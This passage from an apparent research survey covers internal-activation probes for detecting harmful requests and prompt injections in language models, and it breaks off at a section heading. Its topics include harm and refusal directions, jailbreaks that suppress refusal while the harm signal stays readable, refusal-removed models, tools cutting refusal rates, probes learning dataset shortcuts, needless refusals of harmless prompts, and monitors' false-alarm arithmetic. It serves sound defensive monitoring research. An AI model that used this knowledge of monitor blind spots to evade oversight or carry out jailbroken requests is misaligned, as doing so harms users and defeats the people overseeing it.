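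Zhao and colleagues also checked neighboring tokens and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the request. Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore make it detect refusal instead of harmfulness. This makes it more likely that Llorente-Saguer's last-token probe, which performed so well once the turn markers were restored, succeeded partly by detecting refusals that were already forming.

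### Steering with harmfulness and with refusal

Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the angle between them was about 84 degrees (a cosine of about 0.1). Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse.

That result could mean that the model now processes the request as harmful, or only that the steering made words of refusal more likely. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao and colleagues put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should then produce "Certainly", while a push toward words of refusal should produce "No".

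Zhao and colleagues illustrate the pattern in their conference slides with a request about a cake and one about a bomb:

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The bomb request is the more informative case. With the refusal direction added, the model answered that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. This makes sense if the direction mainly promotes words such as "No". If it represented harmfulness, adding it should have reinforced the answer "Certainly".

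A reader of the online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional label for a direction that elicits refusal words, whose meaning depends on the context. They expected the model to produce a mixture of refusals and negative answers if it were not instructed to choose between two words. The objection weakens the claim that this direction represents the concept of refusal, but a misuse monitor depends much more on the harm direction.

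The evidence that the harm direction affects the model's behavior is less consistent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Steering with the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. It also seemed to reverse 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies, but in a run that used random vectors of equal length as a control, it reversed none and pushed the replies slightly toward "safe".

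*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar failure in a multilingual model. The harm signal is strongest in the middle layers, while the changes that produce a refusal grow toward the last layers. These changes are nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 died out before it reached the output. A signal that probes can detect in many models may therefore affect the answer in only some of them.

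Models also differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between pairs of closely matched requests, but copied only the part that distinguishes moral from neutral content. In OLMo-3-7B, this part accounted for 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24% of the effect on refusal, about as much as a single harm direction could explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 79% of the effect on moral judgments and 85% of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals seem to depend on a fairly narrow cue of harm, and Llama's on moral content more broadly. The percentages are rough because they come from only 42 pairs for OLMo and 36 for Llama, but a developer can't assume that a finding about one model's refusals holds for another.

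### What remains of each signal when the model complies

The signals matter most for an early warning when a model answers a harmful request. In those cases, according to Zhao and colleagues, the refusal signal drops but the harm signal mostly stays. With jailbreaks, the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those of answered requests. With some kinds of jailbreak, but not all, the activations at the end of the request still resembled those of harmful requests. Further training that made a model accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged.

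Zhao and colleagues turned this into a detector, Latent Guard, which labels a request according to which group the model's internal state resembles at the end of the request. They tested it on successful jailbreaks, where the signal is high but the model complies, so a refusal log misses them. On Qwen2, Latent Guard recognized 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A developer choosing between the two would also need their false-positive rates on ordinary traffic.

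Refusal-removed models provide a stricter test, because a probe on such a model can hardly be detecting an upcoming refusal. Llorente-Saguer found that the AUROC of the optimized harm direction differed by at most 0.003 between these models and the originals. A direction fitted on the original model also lost at most 0.003 AUROC when applied to the refusal-removed version.

This survival is less surprising given that most of the harm signal lay outside the refusal direction to begin with. Llorente-Saguer's last-token direction, which is computed the same way as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, is about 73 degrees from the max-pooled direction. Subtracting the component along the last-token direction leaves at least 89% of the length of the max-pooled mean difference.

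The results are again worse at the strict threshold than the AUROC suggests. For the plain mean difference, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 4 to 13 percentage points lower in the refusal-removed version of every family. Some of that gap may be noise, but it appears in all four families, so a difference within 0.003 AUROC does not show that a working monitor would perform equally well on both versions.

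### Where recognition turns into refusal

If a model can detect harm and still comply, something between the harm signal and the first word of the answer must determine whether it complies. *SafeDepth*, whose layer-by-layer probes were described earlier, examines this in models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. These models are convenient to test because an experimenter can switch one layer on or off without changing the prompt or anything before that layer.

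One of these models, FlexiDepth, is a version of Llama-3-8B that skips layers only in its upper half (layers 17 to 32). On WildJailbreak, it gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the prompts, compared with 8.3% for the original. Running all the layers during the prompt pass lowered the rate to 9.6%, while running them all only during the answer lowered it to 36.4%. So in this model, whether a refusal follows depends largely on the prompt pass, and specifically on the upper layers, since FlexiDepth always runs the lower half. Running all the layers during the prompt pass also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 12% to 27.6%.

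The harm signal is present by the middle of the network. A probe on the last input token reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as harmful at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer.

*SafeDepth* then tests whether a single later layer can change the outcome. In six cases, skipping one layer during the prompt pass turned a refusal into harmful compliance. In one of them, skipping layer 21 led the model to write a fake news report about a government disaster, which it refused to write when that layer ran. In a seventh case, running a layer that the model would have skipped turned compliance into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change.

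The seven reversals show that the outcome can still change after the harm signal is readable. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, and no evidence about models that always run every layer. The 170 unchanged refusals suggest that refusal seldom depends on a single layer.

A single patching example supports the same conclusion. The experimenters took the layer-16 activations at the last token of a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication flaws and copied them into a request for one on repairing such flaws. The model began, "I am not capable of providing tutorials", and then outlined the repairs. A random replacement of equal size did not have this effect. The patch transferred a tendency to refuse without changing the model's understanding of the task.

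*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the same process on a larger scale. The researchers compare 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions. They examine what the attention step and the feed-forward step (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) each add to the residual stream in every layer.

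They measure recognition with a probe on each addition. For refusal, they convert the residual stream into word probabilities partway through the network, as if the model had to answer at that point, and calculate

refusal evidence = log(total probability of refusal words / total probability of compliance words).

A value of 3 means refusal words are about 20 times as probable as compliance words. The change in this value across a step measures how much the step adds to refusal. If a feed-forward step raises the value from 1 to 3.5 on harmful prompts but from 1 to 1.5 on harmless ones, the step's harm-specific contribution is 2.5 minus 0.5, or 2.

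Harmfulness was easier to read from the attention steps than from the feed-forward steps in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. But the feed-forward steps contributed more of the harm-specific refusal in every instruction-tuned model, mostly near the end of the network.

Harmfulness was already readable in the base models and did not become systematically easier to read after safety training. However, the feed-forward steps added more refusal after training in all 18 pairs of base and safety-trained models, and the median share coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Training seems mainly to have connected an existing signal to a new response. This fits the results from the refusal-removed models, which lose the response but keep most of the signal.

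Some of the late concentration may come from the measure itself, since the last layers of any language model prepare its next word. Weng and colleagues compared refusal words with matched sets of other words and found that the preference for refusal words rose from 1.10 to 4.20 with training, where 1 means no preference. When they changed the early attention steps, the refusal evidence at the end shifted. Resetting the later feed-forward steps to their original values removed much more of that shift than resetting later attention steps did. These results are causal evidence for the link between recognition and refusal, although they concern the probability of refusal words and not complete answers.

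In six models that reason before they answer, the harm signal stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the feed-forward steps added little to the refusal signal until just before the first visible word of the answer. A monitor on one of these models could therefore read the harm signal as soon as the model has processed the prompt, well before a strong refusal signal exists.

The reasoning itself can also change whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson started the reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with text that argued against a harmless request, the model refused in all seven cases. Text that argued for complying with harmful requests reversed 6 of 10 refusals. These samples are tiny, but a measurement taken before the reasoning began could not have reflected text that was added afterward.

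### The same harm score with different answers

The studies above changed activations or layers, but a developer can get a similar effect just by giving the model tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) presented the same harmful requests to eight open models, once as ordinary chat and once with tools that could carry them out. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models had tools and were told to use them. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%. Refusal rates also fell in all eight models when the tools were visible but the models were told to reply in prose.

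With tools, the harm signal weakened much less than refusal did. Harm directions fitted on chat still separated harmful from harmless tool requests with AUROCs of 0.758 to 0.913. Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat and tool requests with similar harm scores. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. Most models refused nearly every harmful chat request regardless of its score, but with tools the score had to be much higher before they refused.

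A second model judged the chat answers, while software checked whether the model being tested had called the harmful tool, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. But the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a drop of 84 points. A developer who calibrated a forecast of refusals on chat would badly mispredict how often the same model refuses as an agent, where a late warning can lead to the most harm.

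Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, test directly whether internal signals predict what a model will do. They are concerned with misbehavior by the model itself, not misuse by its users, but a probe that claims to foresee an answer faces the same difficulty in both cases. They report three negative results:

| Model | Signal | What looked promising | What failed |
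|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Direction separating a fine-tuned version from its base model | Perfect separation, with an AUROC of 1.000 | No alarms in 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where it continued an unsafe answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probes at the end of unsafe text placed at the start of the model's answer | Identified the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999 | The best probe for later behavior reached 0.801 and beat always guessing the commonest outcome by 5.1 points |
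| Gemma-3-27B | Directions for emotions, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail | The emotion readings made sense | They did not differ between two versions of the scenario until the text did, and steering effects looked less specific next to directions for cats or the weather |

The Llama result is the closest to an early warning of misuse. An AUROC of 0.801 means the activations contained some information about what the model would do next. But in five of six combinations, a probe trained on one subject gave no improvement on another, so it had probably learned which subjects tended to go badly. The Gemma result is partly unavoidable, since two scenarios with the same opening must produce the same activations until they diverge.

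Fomin and colleagues use these failures to derive a criterion for when a signal predicts an action. The signal must be available before the model produces the action, and it must keep working on scenarios and actions that its makers did not use to build it. Any effect of steering must also be specific to the concept, so steering along unrelated directions should not produce the same effect. None of the harm probes described so far has passed such a test for predicting refusal or compliance. Most of their makers never claimed that the probes could predict either, since they trained them on labels for requests and not on what the model then did.

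This gap between the harm signal and the model's behavior is useful for detecting misuse. A probe at layer 20 could have flagged the 62 prompts in *SafeDepth* before the user received any of the harmful answers. But this depends on the harm signal surviving the jailbreak. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the model's recognition of harm as well as its refusal, so a monitor is likely to miss those too.

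A high score doesn't distinguish requests the model will answer from those it will refuse, so the developer can't pause or switch to a weaker model only for the requests it will answer. Stepping in on every high score also interrupts exchanges that would have ended in a refusal anyway, and waiting to see the answer means the developer can no longer act before the model responds.

A developer can partly predict whether a model will comply by reading the refusal signal separately from the recognition signal. Weng and colleagues built a system that does this, called Sentinel (unrelated to Liu and colleagues' detector of the same name). After the model processes the prompt, the system uses both signals to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will comply, then adds a short reminder to be careful, to be helpful, or both. Across eight models that did not reason before answering,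 its average error, counting successful jailbreaks and needless refusals, was 30.3%, compared with 38.1% using recognition alone and 35.0% using refusal alone. The test consisted largely of requests that the models had already mishandled, so these rates would not apply to ordinary traffic. In a reasoning model, it would be better to read the refusal signal just before the first visible word, when the user still hasn't received anything.

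## Controlled tests of what a probe has learned

A direction that separates harmful from harmless benchmark prompts may instead reflect another difference between the two groups, such as whether the prompts end in a full stop. In the data Llorente-Saguer used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only final punctuation separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. No prompt in HarmBench or JailbreakBench ended in punctuation, so the same classifier would have missed every harmful request in both.

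Llorente-Saguer deleted the punctuation before fitting anything, but other differences are harder to remove. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) scored AdvBench and Alpaca prompts by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.688. The prompts also differ in vocabulary and in whether they are phrased as questions or commands. Controlled tests change one of these properties while holding the others fixed, or use data from a source the probe was not trained on.

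### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last token's activation at the last layer. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, both of which consist largely of questions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

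| Harmful training set | New prompts from the training sources | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) | Dolly (all harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

A probe that scored almost perfectly on familiar data could miss nearly every harmful request from a new source. Using a larger model did not prevent this, and a probe on Gemma-3-27B detected 0% of such requests.

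To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short word sequences occur in each group. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on data similar to their training data, with most above 95%, so these counts are nearly enough to solve the benchmarks. Two classifiers can get the same score from different information, though, so the probes may not have relied on word counts.

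A rewriting test gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%.

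Alarming words had a similar effect. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process.

Some of the rewrites were garbled requests about a crime, which may not be plainly harmless. The instructions to GPT-4o were to use words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money". Wang and colleagues also do not report testing the probes on rephrased versions of the original harmful prompts. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, the recovery would only be more evidence that the probes respond to phrasing.

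When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models did much better than the probes, correctly labeling 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models can evidently tell malicious prompts from benign ones, so the failure lies in what these probes extracted.

### A shifted threshold

These results seem to contradict those of Llorente-Saguer, whose probes kept an AUROC of about 0.96 on HarmBench without having trained on it. Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. Suppose a probe has a threshold of 3, and all its scores drop by three points on a new dataset:

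| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old dataset | 4, 5, 5.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| New dataset | 1, 2, 2.5 | −3, −2, −1 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The probe still scores every harmful request above every harmless one, but the old threshold is too high to flag any harmful requests. Lowering it to 0 would correct every error, but the developer needs labeled examples from the new dataset to find that out.

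Something similar may happen across languages. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a harm direction computed from ten widely used languages still separates harmful from harmless prompts in less common ones, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, although the scores shift and the models refuse less often. Balani and Panda dispute that the signal carries over intact. In Amharic, their English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.977 with easy harmless prompts, but only 0.561, close to guessing, with harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A new threshold could not fix this, because the probe barely ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. In English, the AUROC stayed at 0.997 even when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

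A uniform drop in scores doesn't fully explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found either, because it would have left the harmful prompts scoring above the harmless ones. In 9 of their 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so its AUROC on those two sets can't exceed 0.90.

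A shift doesn't explain the results for the rewritten prompts either. A stricter threshold might have classified some of them as harmless, but removing a prompt's harmful content usually left it on the harmful side of the threshold, while rephrasing an already harmless prompt usually moved it across. Resetting the threshold doesn't change how heavily the score depended on phrasing.

The two studies also differ in their set-up.

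| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last | Chosen on separate validation prompts |
| Activations | Last token | Highest value of each dimension over all tokens |
| Harmful training data | At most 500 prompts, largely questions | 100 instructions from AdvBench |
| Harmless training data | At most 500 instructions from Alpaca | 100 instructions from Alpaca |
| Classifier | Support vector machine | A single direction |
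| Threshold on new data | Carried over from training | Reset on the test data |

The choice of layer or classifier is unlikely to be the main cause of the probe's failures. When Wang and colleagues moved the probe to the first or middle layer of three models, it still caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten prompts.

The training data are a more likely explanation. A probe trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions can succeed by telling questions from instructions, and it will then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. Llorente-Saguer trained on instructions in both groups, so the probe could not use that shortcut. Swapping the training data while keeping everything else the same would settle this, but nobody has run that experiment.

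### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) fitted Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probe in nearly the same way to five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave it a harder test. The main test set has 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analyzing a malicious program or moderating content.

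The AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary benchmark data but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. With thresholds set on the benchmark data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in roughly 83% to 93% of pairs. That isn't enough for a monitor, which applies one threshold to all requests. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its partner 4. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the false-negative and false-positive rates was still 23% to 33%.

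Other classifiers trained on the same benchmark data flagged fewer of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The original probes rarely raised false alarms on XSTest, so passing XSTest doesn't show that a probe can avoid flagging legitimate work on dangerous subjects. On this evidence, a probe trained on broad benchmark data mainly detects risky topics.

### Holding out a whole dataset

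Developers usually combine prompts from several sources and split them at random, so every source appears in both the training and the test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results, using a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions planted in emails or tool output, and ordinary questions and emails. Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

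| Model | AUROC with random splits | AUROC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of Dolly's prompts and on 17.4% of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer can't tell in advance which of these datasets a new product's traffic will resemble.

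Broader training data seem to help. For the same Llama model, also at the last layer, Wang and colleagues' best result was 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench.

Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from. A second classifier correctly identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

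An AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only harmful prompts, because there are no harmless ones to rank them against, so Fomin pooled the probes' scores from all the rounds. The lower AUROCs therefore reflect both real ranking errors and shifts like the one in the three-point example, and resetting thresholds would recover some of the loss.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some prompts more weight and training the classifier to ignore the source. The best raised performance by 0.7 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 1.75. In one of them, Fomin erased the 16 directions that best identified the source. Detection then rose by 21 points on one set of emails with planted instructions and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Erasing random directions changed almost nothing, which suggests that the cues for source and for harm overlap. If they do, removing the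 source cues also affects the cues for harm.

Even so, the probe had some advantages over text classifiers. With a stricter threshold, it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% and flagged 3.0%. Llama Guard caught far more direct harmful requests, 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%.

### Comparing activations with word counts

A probe that does no better than a word count is hard to justify, since counting words takes little compute and requires no access to the model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared the two on 15 models, using harmful and harmless prompts in new wordings, persuasive framings and jailbreak-style wrappers. One of the detectors was Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues had built on the harm signal at the last token of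 the request.

A classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs ranked the prompts better than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models. Other probes at the same token did about as well as classifiers that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors a separate language model computes from the text.

Detection was better at the last token of the whole prompt. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The detector then caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. But part of this gain came from answers in which the model declined or hedged in words that the automatic refusal check missed.

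Mishra and colleagues also tested whether each signal simply followed the model's own refusals. They took prompts that one model refused and another answered, and checked whether each model's score was higher on the prompts it refused. Scores at the end of the prompt followed the refusals, but scores at the end of the request were largely independent of them, which supports Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal.

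Both signals have a weakness as an early warning of misuse. The signal that doesn't depend on refusal detected harm no better than text classifiers did, and the more accurate signal tends to weaken when the model is about to comply. Latent Guard's good results on persuasive jailbreaks therefore need to be compared with a word-count baseline.

### Adding hard negatives to the training data

If a probe relies on misleading cues, a natural remedy is to train it on harmless examples that contain the same cues. Schwarz found that probes trained on the matched pairs could distinguish harmful from legitimate requests in all three models tested. Balani and Panda also trained a probe on closely matched prompts, from XSTest, and report an AUROC of 0.997 in English.

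In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested this remedy in detail on a related problem, detecting prompt injections. In these attacks, an outsider plants instructions in something that an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. Probes for these attacks reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in the usual evaluation, but a classifier given only seven numbers about text length and position in the conversation reached 0.91 to 0.98.

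Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of hard negatives, clean twins and look-alikes. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without the formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table shows the median share, across six models, of harmless cases that the same kind of classifier flagged. The last column covers harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe was trained on these cases.

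| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Instructions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Standard plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| All additions | 17% | 11% | 33% |

Clean twins did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, so a developer has to know about a misleading cue before collecting examples that counter it. When the training data leave out a kind of harmless text, the false alarm rate can still be as high as the 33% in the last column.

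In the applications the probe was trained on, the full training data raised the share of successful attacks it flagged from 91% to 95%, with a threshold set on normal traffic. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, at 6% for clean twins and 10% for look-alikes, but the probe caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, while a standard probe caught 95%. Its scores were lower overall there, but it ranked those attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, so a new threshold could recover some of the missed attacks.

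### Requiring evidence from several segments

Training on hard negatives doesn't remove every false alarm. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that earlier probes still flagged expert conversations after training on plenty of harmless technical text. They blame how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. If the highest score dominates, the name of one toxin can trigger an alarm in a harmless biology discussion.

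Their probe averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. If one window scores 8 and the others 0, the probe outputs 1, whereas a detector that uses the maximum would output 8. But each window starts just one token after the previous one, so a single striking word can raise many windows at once and still produce a high score. A second change to the training penalizes uneven scores within harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes.

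At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe's true-positive rate was about 36% higher in relative terms than that of a strong earlier probe. If the earlier probe caught 50 of 100 harmful exchanges, the new one would catch 68. In biology, the new probe roughly matched a fine-tuned language model while using 262,000 parameters, compared with about 90 million added for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on a broader collection of high-stakes conversations.

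Tests on chemistry conversations separate the sources of the improvement, using a variant of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. The two training changes together added 1.7 to 2.8 points. Reading the output of the feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream added 6.6 to 12 points, so the residual stream, where probes are usually attached, may be a poor choice for this task.

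He and colleagues found that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms. This is unsurprising, since a chemist at work uses dangerous vocabulary in many segments of a conversation. Their probe is also an exchange classifier, so their results don't show that the method would work on a short request before the model has written anything.

### Rules built from finer concepts

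Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, avoid training a detector on a broad category such as "cybercrime". Their classifier recognizes 23 narrower elements in the activations, including making a threat, building trust, discussing taxes and telling someone to click on something. A developer then combines these elements into logical rules. The rule for phishing is

create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information).

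The fake bank email from earlier would match this rule, but an explanation of how phishing works probably wouldn't, because it doesn't tell anyone to click or provide anything. When a rule matches, a reviewer can see which elements triggered it and at which words. A developer can rewrite a rule without retraining the classifier if the elements it needs already exist.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared these rules with an activation classifier trained on whole misuse categories. They used Mistral-7B and nine kinds of misuse, each with harmless conversations on closely related subjects.

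| Measure | Classifier for whole categories | GAVEL's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average false-positive rate | 7% | Below 1% |
| False-positive rate for phishing | 35% | 0% |
| False-positive rate for election propaganda | 12% | 2% |

The reduction in false alarms is large, particularly for phishing. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the test conversations and the examples that trained the element classifier, so both may share its style. On 1,000 conversations from two public collections, the rules flagged 8.8% of one collection and 0.8% of the other. The 8.8% is much higher than the false-positive rate on the synthetic conversations, which were meant to be harder. GAVEL seems to struggle with unfamiliar data, as simpler probes do.

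The rules also describe what a conversation contains, not what the user wants. A hotel's email asking guests to click a link and confirm a booking meets the phishing rule. The elections rule requires only that the model create content about electoral politics, so a volunteer's leaflet for a local candidate meets it. A company that wants no political writing from its chatbot could use that rule unchanged, but as a detector of harmful intent it would flag every campaign that drafts material with the model.

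## The arithmetic of rare misuse and false alarms

Many of the detectors described so far were tested at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Even at this rate, live traffic contains so many harmless requests that false alarms can far outnumber correct ones.

Suppose a developer receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and screens them with a probe that has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags 80 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.8% of the 10,079 alarms are correct, so a reviewer would read about 126 flagged requests to find each harmful one.

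The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful requests per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision (share of alarms that are correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (a balanced test set) | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and the detector still catches 80% of them, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 harmless requests, for half of the alarms to be correct.

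Researchers make very different assumptions about the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee unethical actions, uses 8% as a realistic figure. At that rate, the example probe would have a precision of 87%. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, the precision of the better fine-tuned detector falls from 89.3% when 10% of inputs are attacks to 43.1% at 1% and 7.0% at 0.1%.

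Computer security researchers knew about this problem, the base-rate fallacy, long before language models. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test never misses a case, only about 1% of the people who test positive are ill. The paper's own detector of malicious computer commands still produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected.

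### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and it mostly reflects thresholds that no one would use for monitoring. It equals the average TPR over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% get a hundredth of the weight. A detector that caught nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.99.

ShieldGemma, a text classifier with 9 billion parameters, is a less extreme example. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, it had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at an FPR of 1%. Among the million requests above, it would catch 30 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

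Much of the gap comes from the choice of harmless prompts. At the same FPR, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on their source, when the harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 15% to 31% when they were XSTest's hard negatives. XSTest supplied a third of the harmless test prompts, probably a far larger share than such prompts have in ordinary traffic. The 30% figure may therefore be too low for a general chatbot, though not for a product whose users mostly work in security or medicine.

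*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds that precision depends as much on the mix of harmless cases as on the rarity of attacks. One of its detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 and was tested at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every correct one. When 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts were correct.

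A very low FPR is also hard to verify. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard formula for the number of harmless examples needed. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most α, m must satisfy

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05.

If a detector raises no false alarms on a set of harmless examples, the set must contain at least 59 examples to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Showing that it is below the 0.008% from the earlier calculation takes about 37,000 examples, which must be independent of each other and representative of live traffic.

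Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Two other monitors, set for at most 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% on new cases.

### Adding a slower detector

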